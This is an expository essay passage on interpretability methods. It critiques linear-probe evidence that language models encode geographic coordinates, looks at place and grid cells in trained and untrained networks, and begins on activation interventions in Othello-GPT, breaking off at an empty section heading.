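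- The second is the town's exact offset from the centre, +2 or −2.

The best linear probe multiplies the first number by 0.94 and the second by 1, then adds a constant. Its R² is 0.94, but it keeps most of the 5-degree errors, which are much larger than the 2-degree offsets, so its correlation within countries is only 0.39. It could avoid these errors only by ignoring the first number, and then it couldn't distinguish the countries.

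Subtracting each country's average activation turns the first number into +5 or −5, which is unrelated to latitude, so the new probe gives it a coefficient of zero. The second number is unchanged and orders the towns perfectly, but R² is now only 0.01 because the offsets account for 1% of the variance in latitude.

The same reasoning fits Llama-2-7B. The ordinary probe minimises the total squared error, nearly all of which depends on getting the country right. After the removal, the activations average zero in every country, so the new probe can't predict differences between countries and can only reduce errors within them. Its R² had to be tiny because only 4% of latitude's variance lies within countries. A correlation of 0.55 explains about 30% of that 4%, or about 1% of the total.

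The true country labels helped the new probe order the test places better only because they were used in training. Subtracting a country's average activation shifts all the predictions for that country by the same amount, which does not change the within-country correlation. The new coefficients would therefore also score 0.55 and 0.53 on Llama-2-7B's unedited activations. Those activations already contained the information about position within countries, in directions that the ordinary probe's training did not favour.

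Barenholtz then asked how much of this ordering word vectors share. After removing the country, he also removed whatever the rest of the static vectors could predict. As a control, he removed random directions that accounted for the same share of the variance.

| Removed from the activations | Llama-2-7B, within countries | Pythia-2.8B, within countries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.20 / 0.12 |
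| Country | 0.55 / 0.53 | 0.47 / 0.49 |
| Country and static vectors | 0.46 / 0.39 | 0.37 / 0.34 |
| Country and random directions | 0.54 / 0.52 | 0.46 / 0.49 |

Word vectors therefore share some of the ordering within countries, but most of the language model's ordering remains after they are removed. This is the study's best evidence that language models encode more than averaged word vectors do, but two unreported tests weaken it. First, Barenholtz doesn't report a probe fitted to word vectors after removing the country from them, and GloVe's 0.06 may understate what GloVe contains for the same reason that 0.35 understates what Llama-2-7B contains. Second, he doesn't report removing the entity vectors, which reach 0.25 and 0.11 within countries with an ordinary probe, about the same as Pythia-2.8B on the same places.

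The ordering of places within a country also doesn't have to come from coordinates. If a model had a feature for each region, such as Lombardy or Sicily, the probe would again learn where each region is, and it would order Italian towns quite well.

### Leaving out whole countries

Gurnee and Tegmark tested the objection that a model encodes only which country a place is in. They left one country at a time out of the probe's training data, then predicted the positions of its places. If the model had only a yes-or-no feature for each country, the Kenya feature would not help a probe trained without Kenyan places. The feature would be off throughout training, so its coefficient would be zero, and every Kenyan town would get the same default position as the towns of any other country left out.

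Gurnee and Tegmark scored each prediction by proximity error, the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to a place's true position than its own prediction is. When a country was left out of the probe's training data, the average error over countries rose from 0.071 to 0.164 for Llama-2-70B and from 0.071 to 0.170 for the 7B model. Random guessing gives 0.5, so they concluded that the probes generalise, though less well.

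But random guessing is too easy a standard. A probe that put every missing place in the middle of the map would also beat 0.5, because the middle is never very far from anything. If places were spread evenly over a disc and the probe located all the others perfectly, its average proximity error on the missing ones would be about 0.29. The real figure depends on how places are spread over the Earth, and Gurnee and Tegmark report only the figure for random guessing. A score of 0.164 is probably still better than guessing the middle, but by a smaller margin than it beats 0.5.

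In Gurnee and Tegmark's maps of the predictions, a country left out of the probe's training data usually appeared in the right direction from the average position of the training places, but at the wrong distance. They describe such predictions as correct in relative but not absolute position, and take them as weak evidence that the model has coordinates of its own and that the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees.

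Overlapping yes-or-no features would produce the same pattern. Suppose each country has its own feature, and Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania also share one for East Africa. Kenya is left out of training, and the places in Uganda and Tanzania lie 35 degrees south of the average training place. For each of those two countries, the East Africa coefficient and the country's own coefficient must add up to about −35. Ridge regression penalizes one large coefficient more than several moderate ones with the same total, so with a very small penalty it gives East Africa about −23 and each of the two countries about −12. Kenya's own feature has a coefficient of zero, so the probe places Kenyan towns about 23 degrees south of the average. That is the right direction and about two-thirds of the right distance, although no activation contains a coordinate.

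Gurnee and Tegmark concede this possibility, noting that a hierarchy of features might not follow national borders. There is some evidence that countries' codes overlap. *The Culture Within* (2026) averaged the activations of three language models for each of 75 countries and compared the distances between these averages. Countries in the same region of the world were about a quarter closer together than countries in different regions. Region explained less than half of the variation in distance, so the codes are related to one another but not arranged like a map.

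### Neighbours in the training data

When a country is left out of a probe's training data, many nearby places remain. Without Belgium, for example, the data still includes places just across the border in France, Germany and the Netherlands. Some of them share a language with Belgian towns and appear in text with the same rivers and railways. A probe can put a Belgian town in about the right position by treating it like these neighbours.

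Ecologists call this a failure of independence between training and test data, and they have studied it longer than researchers who probe language models have. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017) review the problem in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*. When a researcher splits sites at random, most test sites have a similar neighbour in the training set, so a model can score well without learning anything that would hold elsewhere.

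Roberts and colleagues measured the effect by simulating 100 landscapes, each a 50-by-50 grid of cells. The abundance of an artificial species depended on four environmental variables that changed gradually across the grid. They trained a model on each landscape and found its true error by testing it on the other 99. Random splits gave error estimates that were much too low. Leaving out whole blocks of cells gave estimates closer to the truth if the blocks were much wider than the distance over which the model's errors were correlated.

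Information can leak between training and test data through shared groups as well as neighbouring sites. Roberts and colleagues also modelled the habitat preferences of 43 elk from satellite-tracked positions. Splitting the positions at random made the model look outstanding, because every elk appeared in both the training and test sets. Leaving out whole animals lowered the scores and made them much more variable. Splitting the world's places at random is similar, since nearly every country appears in both sets.

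### Leaving out whole continents

Barenholtz used much larger blocks, leaving out each of five continents in turn. The combined R² was negative for every system tested. For latitude and longitude, it was −0.22 and −0.64 for Llama-2-7B, −0.31 and −0.74 for Pythia-2.8B, and −0.52 and −0.89 for GloVe. The entity vectors scored −0.03 and −0.68. The table gives the median errors in degrees, latitude first.

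| Continent missing from training | GloVe | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 24.7 / 32.9 | 19.5 / 16.9 |
| Americas | 19.1 / 141.9 | 26.6 / 152.5 |
| Asia | 12.0 / 76.9 | 6.5 / 70.3 |
| Europe | 37.8 / 38.7 | 34.4 / 23.6 |
| Oceania | 61.2 / 168.2 | 54.4 / 147.8 |
| None (random split) | 12 / 34 | 3 / 8 |

An error of 152 degrees of longitude is most of the way to the opposite side of the globe. If Llama-2-7B has coordinates that cover the whole Earth, a linear probe trained on the other continents doesn't find them.

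This result and Gurnee and Tegmark's don't contradict each other. A probe can place a held-out country in the right part of the world when it was trained on the country's neighbours, yet fail when the whole continent is held out. The metrics also differ. Proximity error compares distances, so a prediction that falls well short of the true location can still score fairly well if few other places come closer, whereas R² is based on the squared error of every prediction, in degrees.

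A negative R² is also easier to get in this test than in a random split. R² compares the predictions with the average of all places, including the held-out continent, but the probe trains only on the other continents. The Americas have 31% of the places, so they lie 1.44 times as far from the average of the other continents as from the average of all five. A probe that always predicted its training average would therefore score below zero. Negative scores show that the probes fail to extrapolate, but not that they do worse than predicting the training average.

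Roberts and colleagues warn that holding out large blocks can make a test unfairly hard. If the held-out block contains values, or combinations of values, that occur nowhere else, the model must extrapolate, and its error will overstate how badly it interpolates. Holding out the Americas leaves almost no training places far west of Europe, and holding out Oceania leaves few that are both English-speaking and far to the south. Australian towns share much of their vocabulary with British ones, which may be why Llama-2-7B's latitudes for Oceania are off by 54 degrees.

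A test between these extremes would leave out each place and everything within a fixed distance of it. For Belgium, a buffer of 1,000 km would remove its neighbours but not all of Europe. Roberts and colleagues found that such buffers worked well in their simulation if they were as wide as the distance over which errors were correlated. Neither Gurnee and Tegmark nor Barenholtz tried such a test.

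Language models did better on time. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods by year of death and left out one period at a time. R² was 0.19 for Llama-2-7B and 0.11 for Pythia-2.8B, but −0.11 for GloVe, −0.16 for Word2Vec and −0.27 for the entity vectors. Three of the five periods have training data on both sides, so this test requires less extrapolation than leaving out the Americas. The language models' scores are low, but only they did better on this test than always predicting the average.

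### Inside the United States and New York

A model that stored only the country would represent every American place identically, so a probe trained on American places would score zero. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes scored 0.80 on their United States list for Llama-2-7B and 0.86 for the 70B model. These results rule out the simplest version of the objection, that the models store only the country. As further evidence, De Sabbata and colleagues found neurons in Mistral-7B whose activity changes gradually from northern to southern Italy.

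The same objection applies to states. Most states are small relative to the country, so an oracle given each place's state would probably score very well. When Gurnee and Tegmark left out one state at a time, the 70B model's proximity error rose from 0.121 to 0.188. In New York City, leaving out a borough raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, close to the 0.5 of random guessing, so whatever the model encodes about the city hardly carries over from one borough to another.

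Barenholtz analysed neither list, so his study doesn't show how well word vectors or group averages would do on them. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) has since tested both lists against a different baseline, the spelling of the names. Spelling alone accounts for half to two-thirds of the raw R² on the world and United States lists, and the probes recover 63% to 77% of the variance that spelling leaves unexplained. For example, if spelling scored 0.5 and a probe scored 0.85, the probe would have recovered 0.35 of the remaining 0.5, or 70%. The result for New York is consistent with the near-failure on missing boroughs.

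Spelling is a weaker baseline than word associations, though. The letters of "San Antonio" may suggest the Southwest, but the words that appear around the name in text can identify Texas. Beating the spelling baseline also doesn't show that a probe can locate places within a state. No study appears to have compared probes with word vectors and state averages on the same American places.

Chu and colleagues probed for positions within single cities in models they had first trained on location data, which lowered the probes' errors. Continuous encodings of the coordinates worked at least as well as coordinates written as text, and often better. Chu and colleagues argue that text would have worked best if models organised geography merely by co-occurrence. But these models had received the coordinates, so the result shows what a model can do with coordinates, not what it learns about a city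 from ordinary text.

Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that the model uses a mesh of reference points at several scales, rather than a pair of coordinates or a list of countries. It would represent each place as a mixture of the nearest points at each scale. With enough levels, this code would locate places as precisely as latitude and longitude do. It would still differ from a long list of region names only if "further north" corresponded to the same change in the activations everywhere.

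Combining the two kinds of test would help show whether a model encodes coordinates or only countries. A researcher could remove country information from the activations, train a probe on every country except Italy, and measure how well it orders Italian towns from south to north. The probe would have learned no coefficients for features specific to Lombardy or Sicily, so those features couldn't help it, but a direction for north shared by all countries still would. Neither study reports this measurement.

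## Do networks that never learned to navigate contain place cells and grid cells?

Networks trained only to recognise objects in photographs contain units that pass common tests for place cells, and so do networks with the same architecture and random weights. Grid cells are harder to produce. Researchers have found them mainly in networks trained to keep track of position, but disagree about whether that training is the cause.

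The names come from recordings in animals, mostly rats. A place cell fires when the animal is in one or a few parts of a room. A head-direction cell fires when the animal faces a certain way, and a border cell fires when it is near a wall. A grid cell fires at many points, which form a regular triangular lattice across the floor. Place cells are in the hippocampus, and grid cells are in the medial entorhinal cortex, which sends signals to the hippocampus.

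### How a unit gets its label

Researchers start from a rate map, which divides the floor into small squares and gives the unit's average activity in each one. They compute scores from the map and compare them with thresholds. A common score for place cells is spatial information:

Σ p(x) × (r(x)/r̄) × log₂(r(x)/r̄)

Here p(x) is the share of time spent in square x, r(x) is the unit's activity there, and r̄ is its average activity. A unit that is equally active everywhere scores 0. A unit that is evenly active in a quarter of the room and silent elsewhere scores 2. A unit that is three times as active in one half of the room as in the other scores 0.19.

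*A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (Wang, Morris and colleagues, 2026) requires a score above 0.2. To count as a place cell, a unit must also have fewer than three separate firing fields, and the largest must contain at least 35% of the unit's activity.

For grid cells, researchers slide a copy of the rate map over the original and record the correlation at every displacement. A lattice gives a pattern with six peaks around the centre. They rotate this pattern and correlate it with the unrotated version, writing ρ₆₀ for the correlation after a turn of 60 degrees. The grid score is

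min(ρ₆₀, ρ₁₂₀) − max(ρ₃₀, ρ₉₀, ρ₁₅₀)

A triangular lattice has a high grid score because it matches itself when rotated by 60 or 120 degrees but not by 30, 90 or 150. A square lattice scores low because it matches itself when rotated by 90 degrees. However, a map with threefold symmetry but no repeating pattern can also score high.

The number of units counted as grid cells depends heavily on the threshold. In the main network of Wang and colleagues, 58 of the 2,048 units score above 0.3, and 542 score above 0.1. Other researchers have used a threshold of 0.8.

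Neuroscientists often set the threshold from the data instead. They shift a cell's firing record in time relative to the record of the animal's position, recompute the score, and repeat this many times. A cell passes if its real score is higher than, say, 99% of the shifted scores. Even then, about 41 units in a layer of 4,096 would pass by chance. Smooth maps, including those of language model units, also need a stricter comparison than an ordinary shuffle, so some researchers compare units with smoothed random noise.

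### Object recognition in a virtual laboratory

Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, looked for place cells and grid cells in networks with no connection to navigation. They simulated an animal moving around a square area in a virtual laboratory. The animal took 24 pictures at each of 289 locations on a 17-by-17 grid, turning 15 degrees between pictures. The researchers fed the resulting 6,936 pictures to the networks one at a time, with no information about movement or the order of the pictures.

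Luo and colleagues tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer, all standard image classifiers from 2014 to 2020. They tested each network both after training on object recognition and with random weights. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across the whole image. The Vision Transformer cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another. The networks' age hardly matters for a baseline, which is supposed to be simple.

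For each layer, they fitted ridge regressions to predict the animal's location, heading and distance from the nearest wall. They tested the regressions on locations left out of the fitting. As baselines, they used random guesses and fixed guesses, such as the centre of the area. In a square, always guessing the centre gives an average error of about 38% of the square's width.

All the networks, trained or untrained, did far better than these baselines, even when the regression used only 30% of the locations. Deeper layers of the trained VGG-16 usually did better than early ones, except for the layer just before the output. The untrained VGG-16 also had low errors, though not as low as the trained one. Luo and colleagues found the untrained Vision Transformer's performance most striking, because it lacks the local filters that might give a convolutional network an advantage with spatial information.

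The split makes the task easier. If 30% of the locations are in the training set, a held-out location away from the edge has a 94% chance of having at least one of its eight neighbours there too. A neighbour is only 6% to 9% of the area's width away, so matching each picture to the most similar training picture would do well. Luo and colleagues didn't leave out whole blocks of the floor, and neither of their baselines uses the picture. A regression on the raw pixels would have shown how much the networks add to their input.

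### Units that look like spatial cells

They then labeled the units using criteria from earlier studies. A place field had to cover at least 10 pixels of the unit's map and at most half of the environment. For head direction, they drew an arrow in each of the 24 directions, with its length set to the unit's average activity in that direction, and averaged the arrows. The average arrow is long if the unit prefers one direction and close to zero if it has no preference. For border cells, they scored each wall by comparing the unit's activity near that wall with its activity in the middle, and a unit passed if any wall's score was above 0.5.

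Many units met the criteria for these cell types in both untrained and trained networks. Luo and colleagues show the shares in pie charts and don't give percentages in the text, but they report that most units in VGG-16 met more than one criterion at every depth. A large group responded to both place and direction. The mix of cell types in a layer had no clear relationship with how well the regression located the animal from that layer.

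To test whether the regressions needed these units, the researchers ranked the units by how strongly they resembled each cell type, removed the top ones, and fitted new regressions to the rest. The new regressions predicted location, heading and wall distance about as well as before, even with a large share of the units removed. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units had a similar effect. Removing the units with the largest regression coefficients reduced accuracy more, but the remaining units still carried some of the information.

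This is good evidence that the labels don't identify units that are especially useful to a regression. It is weaker evidence that the units are "superfluous", because the researchers fitted a new regression after each removal. When thousands of units contain overlapping information, a new regression can use the remaining units to make up for the missing ones. A brain that lost its place cells might not be able to compensate this way, at least not immediately.

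### The reviewers' objections

The journal *eLife* publishes reviews alongside papers. Its assessment calls the findings important and the direct evidence for the conclusion incomplete.

The most detailed objection in the reviews of *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* is that the units resemble brain cells only loosely. Real head-direction cells depend very little on where the animal is. When a prominent landmark moves, their preferred directions all shift together, including those of cells that fire when the animal faces away from it. The network's head-direction units vary with location, which suggests that each responds to something visible in the room. Its border units may respond to a wall seen from a particular angle, whereas many real border cells don't depend on direction. Place units that don't depend on direction would be the most convincing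 match, but they are a small minority in the network and are more weakly tuned than place cells in the brain.

Another reviewer pointed out that the brain's spatial cells keep working in the dark, where a network that receives only pictures would have no input. The virtual room may also have been unusually easy, because its walls have strong and distinctive features. One reviewer asked why the study left out grid cells, the type that ordinary visual responses are least likely to imitate.

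Luo and colleagues kept the networks' weights fixed and used the coordinates only to fit the regressions, which don't affect the labels. A reviewer's objection that a spatial error signal had guided the networks therefore seems mistaken.

In their response, Luo and colleagues say they never meant to model the brain. They offer the networks as a null hypothesis that anyone claiming a special role for a newly found cell type should have to rule out. They planned to blur the pictures to match a rodent's eyesight, try other rooms, and test whether the units change their fields when the room changes, as place cells do. Their response defends the baseline convincingly, but it doesn't support the paper's stronger claim that cell types are superfluous in the brain. A reviewer writes that to support that claim, they would need to show that the brain's cells are quantitatively no better than the control,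 and to explain experiments in which changing the activity of place cells altered behavior.

### Why random weights produce place fields

Place-like units appear in untrained networks because the view changes gradually as the animal moves. Let **v**(x) be the list of pixel values seen at position x, and let a unit add them up with random weights **w**, drawn independently with mean 0 and variance 1. Its input at x is **w**·**v**(x). Averaged over many such units, the product of the inputs at two positions is

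E[(**w**·**v**(x)) (**w**·**v**(x′))] = **v**(x)·**v**(x′)

The right-hand side measures how similar the two views are. Since nearby positions have similar views, a typical unit has similar inputs at nearby positions, so its map is a smooth random surface with hills and valleys. In a wide network with random weights, further layers don't undo this, because pairs of views that start out more similar stay more similar.

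Most networks set negative values to zero or close to it, which removes the valleys and leaves the hills. If only one hill is high enough, the unit looks like a place cell. The same argument applies to direction, because the view also changes gradually as the animal turns. So many units respond to both position and direction because the view depends on both.

The number of fields per unit depends on the size of the room. Suppose the similarity between two positions a distance d apart is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), and a unit is active wherever its input is at least two standard deviations above average. Each unit is then active in about 2% of the room. A standard formula for random surfaces gives an average of about 0.7 fields per unit in a square room 5ℓ wide, 2.2 in one 10ℓ wide, and 7.8 in one 20ℓ wide. In a small room, many units have no field or just one, which matches the textbook description of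 place cells.

Yoram Burak and colleagues showed in *Neuron* in 2025 that the same kind of model fits real place cells. They generated smooth random surfaces, kept only the parts above a threshold, and compared the resulting fields with recordings from rodents and bats in one-, two- and three-dimensional environments. The model reproduced the statistics of the recorded fields, including the irregular sizes and multiple fields that appear in large environments. Many processes can produce a smooth random surface, so this result doesn't show that hippocampal cells have random weights. It does make place fields alone weak evidence of how a system acquired them. *Effective computations for hippocampal place cell phenomena in sparse untrained random networks* makes the related argument that connections which learn to carry information about place can't easily explain many observations of place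 cells.

### Position from the edge of the image

Convolutional networks have another source of spatial information, which Islam and colleagues identified in 2020. These networks usually surround an image with zeros so that a filter applied at the edge has something to cover beyond it, and the zeros indicate where the edge is.

Take a row of seven identical pixels, each with the value 1, and a filter that adds up three neighbours.

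| Layer | Values along the row |
|---|---|
| Input | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| After one filter | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 |
| After two filters | 5, 8, 9, 9, 9, 8, 5 |
| After three filters | 13, 22, 26, 27, 26, 22, 13 |

The input contains no information about position, but after three untrained layers each value indicates the distance to the nearer end of the row. Islam and colleagues found that networks trained on images contained a lot of information about absolute position, and that much of it disappeared without the zero padding.

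This is position in the picture rather than in the room, so it can't by itself explain the results of Luo and colleagues. It can still help explain them, because where a door appears in the picture depends on where the animal stands and which way it faces.

### Grid cells in networks that track position

A random surface has hills at irregular intervals, so it rarely resembles a grid cell's regular lattice. The best-known reports of grid-like units involve networks trained on path integration, which means tracking position by adding up one's own movements. Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks to perform spatial localization*, gave a network its velocity at each step and trained it to output its coordinates. Banino and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, trained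 a network to output the activity of simulated place cells. Both found grid-like units, which seemed to explain why the brain has grid cells.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested this explanation by training more than 11,000 networks to track position in a square arena 2.2 metres wide. They varied the architecture, optimiser, random seed and many other settings, concentrating on combinations close to those that had produced grids before. They counted a network as having learned the task if its average error was below 10 cm, and as possibly having grid cells if at least one unit had a grid score above 0.8.

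Most of the networks learned to track position, but few had even one unit that passed. Whether a network had such a unit depended mainly on what the researchers trained it to output.

| Training target | Grid units |
|---|---|
| Cartesian coordinates | none |
| Polar coordinates | none |
| Simulated place cells with a plain bump (a Gaussian) | none beyond smoothed noise |
| Narrow bump minus a wider bump of equal height | none |
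| Narrow bump minus a wider bump of equal total, with tuned widths | yes |
| The same, with varied widths and several fields per cell | none |

The target that produced grids was a simulated place cell with an inhibitory surround, a ring around its field where its activity falls below the level elsewhere. Real place cells lack this surround, but their fields vary in width and a single cell often has several fields. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the simulated cells this variation, the networks tracked position equally well but the grids disappeared.

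Schaeffer and colleagues also found that earlier papers had left out an important detail. Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had developed a theory of why grids emerge, described their target as the difference of two bumps of equal height, but their code used two bumps of equal sum (a difference of softmaxes). When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the target as the papers described it, they got no grids.

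The results of Banino and colleagues depended instead on dropout, which randomly switched off half of the units in one layer during training. Schaeffer and colleagues found no lattices when they trained the network without it. Sorscher and colleagues had already argued that the hexagonal patterns in the study by Banino and colleagues were indistinguishable from smoothed noise.

### Where the lattice comes from

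The difference between equal heights and equal totals matters because of how training affects the network. According to the theory of Sorscher and colleagues, training approximately amplifies the strongest patterns in a table that records how similar the target is at each pair of positions. If the simulated place cells cover the room evenly, that similarity depends only on the distance between the two positions, so the patterns are waves, for the same reason as in tables of word counts.

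Let the narrow bump have width σ and the wider one have width 2σ. If their totals are equal, the strength of a wave with frequency k in the target is proportional to

exp(−σ²k²/2) − exp(−2σ²k²)

The two terms cancel at k = 0, which corresponds to constant activity across the room. The expression is largest at k = 0.96/σ, a wavelength of about 6.5σ, or 78 cm for σ = 12 cm. If the bumps have equal heights instead, the second term is four times as large. The constant pattern is then the strongest, and no wave stands out. A plain bump has no second term, so its strongest pattern is also the constant one.

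The width of the target therefore sets the spacing of the grid. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this in trained networks, where a wider target gave a larger spacing. The networks can't predict the spacing in the brain, because the researcher determines their spacing by choosing the target width.

Waves of the same length can run in any direction, and the target contains all of them equally. Adding two waves at right angles gives a square lattice, and adding three at 60 degrees gives a triangular one. Which pattern forms depends on the rule that a unit's activity can't be negative. Raising every point to zero or above requires adding 1.22 standard deviations to the triangular lattice, 1.41 to a single wave and 2 to the square lattice. The triangular lattice has tall peaks and shallow troughs, so it loses the least when a network removes negative values.

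Grid-like patterns can arise in a network that never learned to navigate. Dordek and colleagues (2016) used a one-layer network to apply principal component analysis to the activity of simulated place cells. Plain principal components gave square lattices, and components restricted to non-negative weights gave triangular ones. The network received the place cells' activity as input, so it never had to work out where it was from its own movements.

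### The reply

Sorscher and colleagues replied that the results of Schaeffer and colleagues agreed with their own theory, which predicts grids for some targets and not for others. A search that includes many unsuitable targets will therefore find few grids. This is a fair point about the coordinates and the plain bumps, since the calculation above also predicts that those targets should fail.

The reply is less convincing for targets that should work. Schaeffer and colleagues trained 1,086 networks on difference-of-Gaussians targets for which the theory predicts a lattice. Only one had better grid scores than the networks trained with the successful target, and two others with the same settings as that one but different random seeds did not. In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues later concluded that grid cells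 in the brain probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

Both sides accept that the training target matters, but they disagree about whether its shape is a reasonable assumption about the brain or a choice that builds grids into the result. Real place cells lack the inhibitory surround, and realistic variation between them removes the grids, so path integration alone doesn't seem to be enough to produce grids.

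The brain's grid cells may still serve path integration. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *if grid cells are the answer, what is the question?*, argue that later work has strengthened this link, because circuit models that track position match recordings of real cells. They also point to a harder test than the grid score, which is whether a model reproduces the brain's grid modules. Each module is a group of grid cells with the same spacing, and the spacing grows by a factor of about 1.4 from one module to the next. Accounts based only on efficient coding can produce hexagonal patterns but not modules, and according to their analysis, several modules require both path integration and a nonlinear objective. Almost all of Schaeffer and colleagues' networks that formed grids had a single module.

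### Predicting recordings from mice

Networks can also be judged by how well they predict the activity of real neurons. In *Explaining heterogeneity in medial entorhinal cortex with task-driven neural networks*, Nayebi and colleagues (2021) used linear regression to predict the rate maps of mouse neurons from those of network units. Their best networks explained nearly as much of the variation in one mouse's neurons as other mice's neurons did.

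Schaeffer and colleagues found this puzzling, since these networks used the unrealistic target and had only one grid module. They suspected that the regression rewards variety. A network whose maps vary in many independent ways gives the regression more to combine, whether or not its units resemble neurons. They measured the variety with the participation ratio,

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component. Ten equally strong components give 10, and one dominant component gives about 1. When they trained the five architectures from that study again, those with higher ratios were also the ones with better published scores. They caution that this correlation is not yet strong evidence. If they are right, the comparison has the same weakness as a probe with too many coefficients, and smooth random maps of equal variety would be a useful baseline.

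### Both cell types from predicting the next observation

Wang and colleagues' model has no place-cell target and never receives its coordinates. At each step, the network gets a partly masked observation of its surroundings, along with its speed and how far it has turned, and predicts the next observation. Half of its 2,048 units receive this input directly, and the other half receive signals only from other units. Each unit is either excitatory or inhibitory, as neurons are.

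After training, the main network had 307 place units and 58 grid units. Across ten networks that differed only in their random seeds, the number of place units was stable (mean 299, standard deviation 5), but the number of grid units varied widely (mean 30, standard deviation 19). When Wang and colleagues let each unit be both excitatory and inhibitory, the number of grid units fell from 58 to 3. When they let the network learn a constant offset for each unit, no units qualified as grid units, although place units still formed. Both types still appeared when they removed the information about movement.

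They also trained 1,000 networks with different levels of noise, masking and activity decay, using one random seed for each combination. Place units appeared in nearly all of them. Grid-like units were more common at high noise and did not appear when much of the input was masked. For this test, the researchers lowered the grid threshold to 0.1 and don't report how many smooth random maps would pass it. The sweep also stopped at a noise level of 0.45, although the main network used 0.8. The results therefore show that place units are robust in this model, but are much weaker evidence about proper lattices.

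The observations are themselves smooth random maps. Wang and colleagues made each of the 1,024 input channels by smoothing random noise over 6 to 12 cm in an arena 220 cm wide. Because the arena is so much wider than the bumps, a random mixture of the channels would have many fields and would fail the rule requiring fewer than three. Training does seem to matter. Wang and colleagues mark when the number of units of each type first exceeds five during training, with place units reaching that number earlier, which implies that the network had almost none at the start. They don't report a separate count for untrained networks. Like the networks of Schaeffer and colleagues, the model produced only one grid module.

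### What an untrained network can rule out

If units in an untrained network meet the criteria for place cells as often as units in a trained one, finding place cells in the trained network is not evidence that training produced a map. Researchers also use untrained networks as baselines for models trained on board games.

The comparison has to measure how much spatial information each network contains, as well as whether it has place units. Both the trained and untrained VGG-16 had place units, but the trained one located the animal more accurately, so training added something. It may have improved the detection of doors and shelves, which would help to locate the animal without any learning about space.

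An untrained network still has an architecture and an input, and either can supply the spatial structure. In the virtual laboratory, the pictures supplied most of it. If a network receives only velocities, its current input doesn't reveal where it is. It has to remember and add up its earlier movements, and random weights are unlikely to do that accurately over a long walk. The networks of Schaeffer and colleagues therefore learned through training to track position to within 10 cm, although most of them had no grid cells.

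A symmetric room can separate these cases. In a square room with four identical walls and no other landmarks, each view repeats at four positions, one for each quarter turn. A network that processes one picture at a time must respond identically at all four, trained or not. A network that tracks its movements from a known starting point could distinguish them.

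## Does the model use the map that a probe reads from it?

A small network trained on moves in the board game Othello uses the board position that a probe finds inside it. When researchers changed that position inside the network, its next moves were legal on the changed board. The evidence that language models use their maps of the Earth is much weaker, because the experiments lack important baselines or test something other than the model's own output.

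A probe's score can't show whether the model uses the map. Suppose an activation contains a town's latitude twice, as its first number and again as its second, and the model's later layers read only the second. A probe that reads the first number has an R² of 1, but a researcher could delete that number without affecting the output. Barenholtz removed directions from word vectors, but this doesn't show whether the model uses the map either, because he measured what a new probe could still recover, not the model's subsequent output.

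### Changing an activation on purpose

An intervention changes the activation and checks whether the output changes as the map predicts. For a linear probe with coefficients **w**, the smallest edit that moves the probe's estimate by Δ is

**x**′ = **x** + (Δ / ‖**w**‖²) **w**

where **x** is the original activation. To move Nairobi 40 degrees north, a researcher sets Δ to 40, puts **x**′ back into the model and lets the remaining layers run. If the model uses this direction as latitude, it should now answer questions about Nairobi as if the city were in Turkey.

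The simplest baseline is to leave the activation unedited and count how often the output already fits the new location. Another is to add a random vector of the same length, to check whether any change of that size would alter the answer. This is a weak control, because in an activation of 4,096 numbers a random vector typically moves the probe's estimate only 1/64 as far as the real edit does, or about 0.6 degrees in this example. A stricter control is an equally long edit along a direction that encodes something else about cities, such as their population. The latitude edit should also not change answers to unrelated questions.

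A large edit can break a model's calculations whatever the edited direction means. A drop in accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that the model uses the map than a change to one particular new answer.

Even if an edit changes the model's answer as predicted, that doesn't prove that the model has coordinates. In the earlier example of nine towns in Norway, Italy and Kenya, the activations had one feature per country, and the latitude probe's coefficients were 61, 42 and −1. Adding α times these coefficients to a Kenyan town's activation turns (0, 0, 1) into (61α, 42α, 1 − α). If the model outputs the country with the largest feature, its answer switches from Kenya to Norway once α exceeds 1/62. The answer moves north, as a map would predict, even though the activations encode only each town's country.

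The model's answer never changes to Italy during the edit, because the Norwegian feature always grows faster than the Italian one. A model that used latitude itself would answer "Italy" partway through. Researchers could tell the two models apart by making the edit in small steps and recording the order of the answers.

### A board inside a network

Othello is a good game for testing interventions because researchers always know the true state of the board. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

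In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from a list of earlier ones, such as "C5" or "D6". They gave it no board or rules. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. To check for memorisation, they also trained a version on random games that excluded those opening with C5, a quarter of the possible games. That version's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

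They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest probe error among the eight layers.

| Network | Illegal top predictions (%) | Linear probe error (%) | Nonlinear probe error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29 | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 5.17 | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random games | 0.01 | 20.4 | 1.7 |

The untrained network's error is below the 47% that comes from always guessing "empty", but reaching it requires no knowledge of the colours. Knowing only which squares are occupied and guessing their colours at random gives an error of half that 47%, or 23.5%. The list of moves already shows which squares are occupied, and random weights preserve much of this information. The nonlinear probe's 1.7% error on the trained network does require information about the colours. The probe's flexibility alone doesn't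 explain that result, because the same kind of probe gains almost nothing on the untrained network.

### Editing the board

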